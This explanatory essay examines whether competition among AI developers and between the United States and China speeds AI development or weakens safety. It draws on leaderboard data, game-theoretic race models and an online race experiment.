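# Does competition shape AI development? How to weigh the evidence for an AI race

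## What exactly is being claimed

"AI race" is the common name for the contest to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and the United States and China compete for economic and military advantage. Many people inside and outside the industry believe this rivalry makes developers move faster and take less care than they otherwise would. The choice of policy depends on whether they are right. If a company skips tests because its rivals would overtake it, a rule that binds every company should help. If it skips them out of optimism, or because investors want revenue soon, removing its rivals would change little.

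Few companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, covers the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also scores models on its Capabilities Index, which it computes from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks. According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

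A typical model stayed in the lead for seven weeks, but companies stayed there longer. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to o1, also from OpenAI, which held it for another 98 days, so the company led for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score, however small, as a new lead. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 in October 2025 with 150.5 points against 150.0, although the margin of error on each score is several points. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only changes between companies and finds 12 from March 2023 to November 2026. The contest is close on either count, but it is harder to tell whether it has become closer. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the shorter leads as a sign of fiercer competition, but also calls GPT-4 an outlier at its launch and notes that the jumps between leaders have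 become smaller. If companies release small improvements often instead of large ones rarely, the average lead will shorten even if nobody is trying harder to win.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who talk about the race tend to make several claims at once. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think a race "between labs, companies and countries" may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

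There are three claims in this kind of talk, and each could be true without the others:

- the speed claim: rivals make AI developers move faster;
- the safety claim: rivals make AI developers spend less on safety or accept more risk;
- the arms-race claim: the United States and China are in an arms race.

All three are about cause, so each needs a comparison with a world without the rival. *Competitive pressure* is the extent to which a developer acts differently because it has rivals. A market full of rivals could therefore have no competitive pressure, if every company in it would have done the same things alone. A *race* is a kind of competition in which arriving earlier than rivals brings a reward that later arrivals do not get. If a late entrant with a better product can win the same customers, the companies are competing but not racing.

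### The speed claim

The outcome to measure here is pace, which could mean the months between starting a model and releasing it, the capability a developer adds in a year, or the money and computing power it commits to training. The comparison is with the pace the same developer would set if it had the same technology, funds and demand for its products but nobody close behind. No one can observe that situation, so the nearest substitutes are moments when competitive pressure changes but little else does, such as when a rival announces a release date or one company gets far ahead.

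The claim would be weaker if developers kept to their schedules whether or not a rival was about to release something, and if a company with a long lead worked as fast as one with no lead. OpenAI's year in front with GPT-4 is a limited test of the second condition because it is a single case. OpenAI also could not see how far along its rivals' unreleased models were, and a company that thinks its rivals are close will hurry even when it is well ahead.

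A rise in speed over time is much weaker evidence of a race than it looks. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but was very uncertain about that figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So pace can double because the tools improved. The doubling alone doesn't show whether Anthropic adopted those tools so eagerly because of its rivals or would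 have wanted them anyway.

Financial pressure is similarly hard to separate from competitive pressure. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and argues that developers must outpace competitors to profit from it. That is plausible, but a company with no competitors would also owe its investors a return on spending of that size, and would have its own reasons to ship early.

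### The safety claim

A researcher could measure at least two aspects of safety. One is effort, meaning the staff, computing power and testing time that a developer gives to making its systems safe. The other is the risk it accepts, which shows in the test results it will tolerate at release and in what it does when a test goes badly. The claim is about how these differ from what the same developer would have spent and tolerated without rivals. If developers tested as long and held to the same release standard when a rival was close as when none was, that would count against the claim, and even more so if they became stricter.

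Most versions of the safety claim depend on a *speed-safety trade-off*, meaning that time or resources spent on safety delay a product or a capability. If there is no such trade-off, a developer can speed up without taking less care. Suppose a company with no rival would train a model for twelve months, test it for three, and release it only if it passed. When a rival appears, the company rents twice as many chips and finishes training in seven months, but it still tests for three months and applies the same pass mark. The speed claim is true of this company, because competition led it to release the model five months sooner, but the safety claim is false, because its testing and standards did not change.

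Even in this simple case, the answer depends on the measure. If the company doubles its chips but gives its safety team the same number as before, the amount of computing power for safety is unchanged, but its share of the total has halved. People could report whichever measure supports their view, so researchers have to choose one before they see the data. The few real figures also depend on how safety work is measured. According to Globaia, Anthropic put 6 percent of its research computing power into safety in one week of July 2026, counting work that helped capability and safety equally as capability work. A figure for one week at one company doesn't show a trend, or what the share would have been if OpenAI did not exist.

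The example also doesn't show that speed is harmless. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that developers may have to slow down so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities. In the invented case, banks, hospitals and software makers have five fewer months to repair their defences before a stronger model arrives, however carefully the company tested it. Someone can therefore worry about the speed claim and still think the safety claim is mistaken.

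This is also why a close contest does not by itself show that safety suffers. Safety might suffer because, when two companies are level, a little extra effort can decide which of them leads, so each week of testing can seem to risk falling behind. But customers can also push companies to make their models safer. A hospital choosing between two equally capable models may well pay more for the one that does not leak patient records, so companies that want its business have to compete on safety. However, customers pay for the safety that protects *them*. If a model helps a criminal break into a stranger's computer, the stranger had no part in the sale. Rivalry could plausibly improve the kinds of safety buyers care about while weakening the kinds that protect everyone else, and formal models of races give different net effects depending on their assumptions. A table of who led the index and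 for how long cannot settle the question, because it does not measure safety. A company's decision to loosen a published safety commitment would not settle it either, because the cause of that change would still be unknown.

### The arms-race claim

An *arms race* is an unusually fast build-up by two or more states, each reacting to the other. The actors are governments, so a leaderboard of American companies is almost no evidence about it. The outcome to measure is what each state builds or pays for: military AI systems, computing capacity for the armed forces, and public research funding. This should be compared with what the United States would have built if China had not been building up, and the reverse. It would count against the claim if the build-up were no faster than ordinary growth in a promising technology, or if it were fast but each government were following its own economic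 plans and budgets without responding to the other.

The outcome of an AI race is harder to measure than that of earlier arms races, when one could count battleships, missiles or bombs, as James Lewis points out in an essay for CEPA, a think tank. There are many statistics about AI but little agreement on which matter, so writers can pick the ones that support the story they prefer. Lewis rejects the arms-race label because he sees AI as mostly a business competition among private firms, though others defend the label.

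Statements about rivalry are common, but they are weak evidence for this claim. Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in AI and that America and its allies should avoid "squandering" their advantage over China. This shows how a developer describes the contest, and perhaps what it hopes governments will do, but not that a government is building faster because of the other side. Export controls on chips are ambiguous evidence too. They are hostile, but they hold the other side back, and the definition requires a build-up of one's own.

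### Why the record is thin

There are too few AI companies and too few years of data to compare developers under heavy competitive pressure with developers under little. There are about five large frontier developers, and they aren't independent cases because they watch, copy and hire from one another. A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one to a pilot in September 2023 and lists twelve developers with such policies. That leaves about three years of evidence on whether companies have kept their written safety rules under pressure.

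Most of the decisions that matter are also private. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to estimate the proportion from public data, but a commenter objected that this cannot be done because the companies publish little of their work on frontier models. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret will look far more devoted to safety than it is.

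Outside inspection has helped only partly. METR had internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic, but the company removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons concern rivals, so competition is part of the reason that evidence about it is missing. A planned check of how Anthropic divides computing power between capability and safety would have been direct evidence on the safety claim, but Globaia notes that Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached conclusions.

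When the evidence about a new technology covers only a short period, people usually turn to the longer histories of older ones, but no past technology closely matches AI. Governments ordered battleships and nuclear missiles. Private firms make cars and medicines, but a car does not help its maker design the next car, as AI models now help Anthropic's researchers build the next models. Each comparison fits in some respects and fails in others, and four terms help track how using these comparisons affects the answer.

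A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to learn from. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian lists ten arms races and finds that five ended in war, a base rate of 50 percent. A colleague thinks the list is too narrow, adds thirty tense rivalries without a rapid build-up, none of which ended in war, and gets 12.5 percent. Both did the arithmetic correctly and may agree about every event on both lists, but their answers differ by a factor of four because they disagree about which cases resemble the present one.

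*Prevalence* is the share of cases in a defined population in which a threat is present. If two of the five large frontier developers have shortened their safety tests because of rivals, the prevalence of that threat is 40 percent. One company more or fewer would change the figure by 20 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust a precise number. The figure also depends on the population chosen, since the same two companies are about 17 percent of the twelve with published safety policies.

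A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some kinds of cases are more likely to be recorded than others. Journalists write about a model that a company rushed out ahead of a competitor, but seldom about one that launched on schedule with all its tests complete, so news stories will make rushed launches look more common than they are. Secrecy can distort the record in the other direction, because a company that quietly drops a test has good reason not to mention it.

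## What race models predict, and under which conditions

A race model is a small mathematical game. Its author decides who the players are, what they can choose and what each outcome is worth to them, then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. The model shows what follows from these assumptions, but it does not measure the competitive pressure on any real company. If the author assumes that safety work takes time, the model cannot be evidence that it does. A model can still help test the speed claim and the safety claim by turning them into predictions that can be checked against the record, such as what should happen when a fourth company joins three others.

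### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

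Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success to a team depends on *enmity*, or how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and skill somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams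 have a reason to cut safety. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at complete safety.

When no team knows its own skill or its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum skill of 1, the level is 0.5. Having four teams instead would lower it to 0.25 and raise the risk to 75 percent. If there were still two teams but the maximum skill were 2, both would choose complete safety, because skill would usually decide the winner and cutting safety would gain them too little.

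Information about skill can make disaster more likely. With two teams, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent if each team knows its own skill but not its rival's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, and it sometimes wins because its rival is weaker still. The risk is also about 67 percent if both teams' skills are public. The more skilled team then always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as it can without making it worthwhile for the other team to overtake. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead in skill, so closer contests are more dangerous. A lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means 90 percent.

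These results depend on the parameter values. At an enmity of 0.5, the same formulas give zero risk if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, 42 percent if every team's skill is public, and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill ranging up to 6, the risk is about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

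Armstrong and colleagues built a trade-off between speed and safety into the score, so their model predicts how rivalry would affect safety if that trade-off exists. The model does not include time, so it cannot predict whether rivalry would make AI arrive sooner.

### More companies

It is more natural to model the trade-off between speed and safety as a budget, because chips and staff that work on speed cannot work on safety at the same time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources this way while competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. To isolate the effect of competition, the paper holds the industry's total resources fixed and varies how many firms share them. In this model, when there are more firms, more of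 the industry's resources go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

Suppose one firm owns all the chips. Working faster gets it the prize sooner, but it has no rival who could win the prize first. Now split the same chips among four firms. Working faster now also helps each firm win the prize before the others do, while much of the benefit of its safety work goes to the other three, because a disaster would hurt them all. Each firm therefore moves some chips from safety work to faster development, even though the total number of chips is the same.

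The model also has a critical market size. If there are more firms than this, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. If there are fewer, the expected value is positive. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that firms race despite the negative expected value because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

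An example with invented numbers shows why a firm might join a race even when it expects a loss. Suppose the prize is worth 100, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and AGI built at racing speed has a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster. A firm alone in the market would expect 60 percent of 100 minus 40 percent of 200, or −20, so it would not build AGI on those terms. But if rivals are going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −80. With four equal firms, each has a quarter of the chance at the prize, so a firm that takes part can expect −65, which is better than staying out.

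The example assumes that leaving the race doesn't change the danger. If one firm's departure cut the chance of disaster from 40 percent to below 32.5 percent, that firm would do better to leave. A company that says "they will build it anyway" is predicting how its rivals would respond if it left, and it could be wrong.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to the University of Chicago Harris School, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms then have enough to pursue both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make development less safe in a small market.

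Models differ on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) describes players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model, so the difference probably doesn't come from rival schools of thought. The two models have different set-ups, and nobody has shown which is closer to the AI industry.

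### When rivals might hold back

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once, but AI companies make new decisions every few months, after seeing what their rivals released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than full speed and that neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk usually grows as capability gets further ahead of safety.

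Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, but if both advance equally, both earn more. They therefore give up some profit by holding back, even if they do it together. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both went at full speed, but by only 5 percent if both slowed to the pace of safety knowledge, which improves half as fast. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms are better off holding back together only if racing carries a *hazard*, or chance of disaster per unit of time, equivalent to at least 5 percent a year. Even then, each firm would be tempted to pull ahead.

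The outcome depends on how large the hazard is:

- at low hazard, both firms race and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium;
- at intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both possible;
- at high hazard, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is.

Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favour pacing, but the racing equilibrium remains even if safety knowledge improves almost as fast as the firms can go.

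In the intermediate case, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so the same technology and the same potential profits can lead both to race or both to hold back. If AI companies are in this range, the fact that they are racing would not show that they had no alternative.

The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so an accident that ruins other people but leaves both firms in business does not deter them. The hazard could therefore be low for the firms and high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

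Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model in private for some time before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so cheating becomes more attractive. Ignorance is safest in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, but there a team that learns its rival is close can only adjust its single choice of safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and hold back only as long as the other does.

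### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Knowing which incentive makes companies hurry helps in choosing a policy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates three incentives. *Discounting* is the preference for income now over income later, which a company would have even without rivals. The *hazard externality* arises because each company's speed adds to a danger that all companies share, so each one counts only part of the harm it causes. The *contest* is the chance to take commercial leadership from a rival by arriving earlier.

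Gan models a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power goes into research on more capable AI. A delay gives safety research more time and usually lowers the danger, and a company accepts another month's delay only if the reduction in hazard is large enough. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, the required reduction is 0.25 percent, which is just the monthly discount rate. A company that chooses for itself counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it needs three times as much, or 0.75 percent. It would also lose some of its chance at the prize, and making up for that takes another 7.5 percent. The total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times what the common rule requires. In symbols, it is

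Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the discount rate, *π* the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With one company, the formula reduces to *r*, the same as under the common rule. The whole difference therefore comes from having rivals, and the shared hazard and the contest are two ways in which they create competitive pressure.

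In the main calculation, the racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research and complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule nearly halts this research, reducing its share of computing power to 0.06 percent. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. If the rule could delay completion by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

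When Gan removes the contest but keeps the shared hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes over 90 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each company first takes into account all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the shared hazard multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard acts as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

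| Share of the gap that removing the contest closes | 75 percent chance at full speed | 25 percent chance at full speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower setting, the shared hazard therefore accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does. That affects the choice of remedy, because sharing the prize would weaken the contest but would not make a company pay for the danger it creates.

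### What Gan put into the calculation

The 18 months of racing, the 75 percent chance and the number of companies are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the discount rate, the size of the prize and the growth rate of computing power, and assumed that racing companies would use half of their computing power for capability research. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model chose that share, and used no data on real companies to set it.

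Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75 of the 8.3 percent needed to explain such fast research, and the calculation attributes the rest to the contest. If real companies also hurry because investors want revenue or because managers underestimate the danger, this method would count those motives as part of the contest. The result is therefore how strong the contest would have to be if nothing else explained the assumed speed.

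No contest strength produces the assumed speed if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month then carries so much danger that a company whose rivals spend half their computing power on research would do better either to go as fast as possible or to slow almost to zero. There is also no such contest strength if a twelve-month pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from using powerful models rather than training new ones.

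Gan's division also fails when the risk of catastrophe is low. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the shared hazard alone push companies past the assumed research share, which leaves nothing to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not limited to a full-speed takeoff, and Gan reasonably expects the risk in that case to be higher. But someone who puts the full-speed risk at about 10 percent could not use the division.

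In the same model, if one company slows to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a credible promise by one firm to slow down should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with a company's other value, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

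Gan also considers agreements to audit safety without limiting speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because faster research would now be less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

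These results apply mainly to the speed claim. Companies in the model do not choose their own safety share, so the model cannot show whether rivalry would lead them to cut it. They also earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, and Gan notes that including such income could change how fast they race.

### The prisoner's dilemma dispute

Axios and others describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which requires that racing be each side's better choice whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that this condition fails once the danger is large enough. In its game, two sides can each build superhuman AI or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that wins with a controllable AI gains as much as the other loses, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner loses control of its AI, both suffer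 a disaster.

Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, and building carries a 5 percent chance of a disastrous loss of control. If the rival pauses, building is worth 0.5 (0.95 − 0.45) and pausing is worth 0. If the rival also builds, building is worth −0.45 and pausing −1.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by building whatever the other does, but both do worse when both build (−0.45) than when both pause (0).

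At a 20 percent chance, building alone is worth −1, so a side that expects its rival to pause would rather pause too. If it expects the rival to build, building is still better, at −1.8 compared with −2.6 for pausing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Both sides prefer a joint pause and neither gains by breaking it, but each needs to be confident that the other will keep to it. With these payoffs, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance rises above 10 percent.

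The essay's author notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. But the threshold depends on the payoffs, and a commenter doubts that disaster is always much worse than winning is good. A leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age might value an early victory very highly. If he thinks winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

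*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) reaches a conclusion close to the essay's, although its title suggests the opposite view. In its model, two countries each choose between ordinary development and faster development with less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. However, the model assumes that one country is certain to build AGI, so neither can choose a world without it.

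So the two sides disagree less about the logic than the titles of their papers suggest. The outcome depends on how large the danger and the prize seem to the people who decide. A government that thinks the danger is small will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the danger is large. Even if two governments both fear disaster, a treaty between them could fail if neither can check what the other is doing.

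### Does uncertainty reward waiting?

Another reason to expect restraint comes from the finance concept of a *real option*, which is the chance to make an investment later without any obligation to make it. If an investment is irreversible and its result uncertain, a firm can often gain by waiting until it knows more, and the value of waiting rises with the uncertainty. Rivalry weakens this reason to wait because someone else may take the prize first, but it may not remove it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites work by Weeds in which rivals delay together when uncertainty is high enough. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also modelled a race to use a risky technology in which waiting allows more learning.

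Tan argues that the case for waiting fails for AGI, because the loser of the race would suffer the catastrophe as well. Suppose deployment costs 10, has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each side loses 100. A side with no rival would gain from deploying only if the prize were above 120. But if a rival is about to deploy, a side that waits still faces an expected loss of 50 from a catastrophe. Because it faces that loss either way, it does better to deploy first whenever the prize is above 20. When the prize is between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both sides prefer to go first even though they expect a net loss. If each side stood to lose 200 in a catastrophe, the range would extend from 20 to 220, so a larger catastrophe would not deter a side whose rival is about to deploy.

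The problem gets worse when a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose one side believes its AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent. By deploying first, it expects to avoid 10 in losses from catastrophe, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would go first for any prize, however small. The developers who worry most about a catastrophe could therefore be among the fastest, if they trust their rivals less than themselves.

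The argument relies on a rival who is about to deploy. Likewise, in the essay's stag hunt, building beats pausing by 0.8 when the other side builds, however bad the disaster would be. But the essay also allows for an outcome in which neither side builds. Tan treats the race as already under way and omits that outcome. Fudenberg and Koh find that a large enough hazard rules out racing, because in their model a firm can pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to survive. The disagreement is about whether one side's restraint can change what the other does.

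Tan's calculation also only partly answers the original case for waiting. Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to later research, so the thresholds of 20 and 120 don't account for uncertainty. The argument shows that fear of losing the prize can outweigh a shared catastrophe, but not how much uncertainty would make both sides wait.

The size of the prize for first place has a clearer effect. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the lower threshold in the example would double from 20 to 40. If the prize were split equally, neither side would have a reason to hurry to be first.

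### Predictions to check

The number of rivals is the easiest of these conditions to observe, but the models give conflicting predictions about its effect. Their predictions about the prize are mostly consistent, but the prize is much harder to measure because it depends on what executives and governments believe second place would be worth. Information is difficult to assess because its effect depends on how fully and quickly companies share it. Gan finds that if every company immediately published all its capability research, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule, but partial or delayed publication would bring back some of the competition. Experiments can test whether people make the choices these equilibria require. The table lists the main predictions for real developers and the observations that would count against them.

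| Condition | Main prediction | Exception or contrary prediction | Evidence against the main prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | More rivals mean more speed (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan) | More players are less reckless (Polborn) | Developers keep the same pace after a strong competitor enters |
| Closeness | A leader takes more risk as its known lead shrinks (Armstrong and colleagues) | Level firms may hold back together while a firm that is behind hurries (Fudenberg and Koh) | Leaders test as long with a rival close behind as with a long lead |
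| Information about rivals | Hidden progress makes restraint harder (Fudenberg and Koh) | Knowing how skilled the teams are raises risk (Armstrong and colleagues) | Restraint lasts as long when rivals can hide their progress as when they cannot |
| Prize for first place | A larger advantage over second place means more hurry (Tan; Gan; Abraham and colleagues) | A high enough hazard can rule out racing (Fudenberg and Koh) | Developers hurry just as much when they expect second place to pay nearly as well |

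## What experiments and other industries show

People may not behave as race models predict, and there is too little evidence from AI companies to tell. But people in many other fields also choose between speed and care while their competitors face the same choice. New York State has more than 11,000 stations that test vehicle emissions, and some have several competitors within two blocks while others have none. Biologists have worked out the structures of many thousands of proteins, and a public database scores the quality of each structure. With so many cases, researchers can compare work done under more and less competitive pressure, then ask whether AI is similar enough for the findings to apply.

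The settings most like AI development tend to have the weakest data. An online game can copy the structure of an AI race, but the players risk only a few pounds. Emissions-testing stations are real businesses with a lot to lose, but they aren't trying to invent anything. Studies of either can show how rivalry changes behaviour, but not how large the effect is at an AI company.

### Copying a rival's risks

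In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

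Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

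These rules made it tempting to pull ahead. In a nine-round race with a 60 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 points, while the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie and can expect about 27 points each.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions: people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. Both predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Their attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, did not significantly predict their choices.

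The researchers added the 10 percent condition later, and participants in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer significant in a statistical model (a regression) that accounted for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and partners' influence on each other.

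The main findings come from an exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns the researchers had not predicted. Such patterns are more likely to be due to chance. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. For participants in a roughly level race who had chosen Safe the round before, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in that previous round (a coefficient of 0.607 in the fullest regression). That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

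In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the odds were only about 1.3 times higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. So it is plausible that people copied their rivals' risks, but the estimated size of the effect depends on the method.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the regression that included each participant's first choice, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a result just within the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.048). Without the first choice, the estimate was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a round in which the participant chose Unsafe and the rival chose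 Safe, a bigger lead instead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

The rules of the game may also partly explain why trailing players chose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra points at no risk. An AI company that is behind doesn't have this protection, because its model can cause an accident even if it isn't the best on the market.

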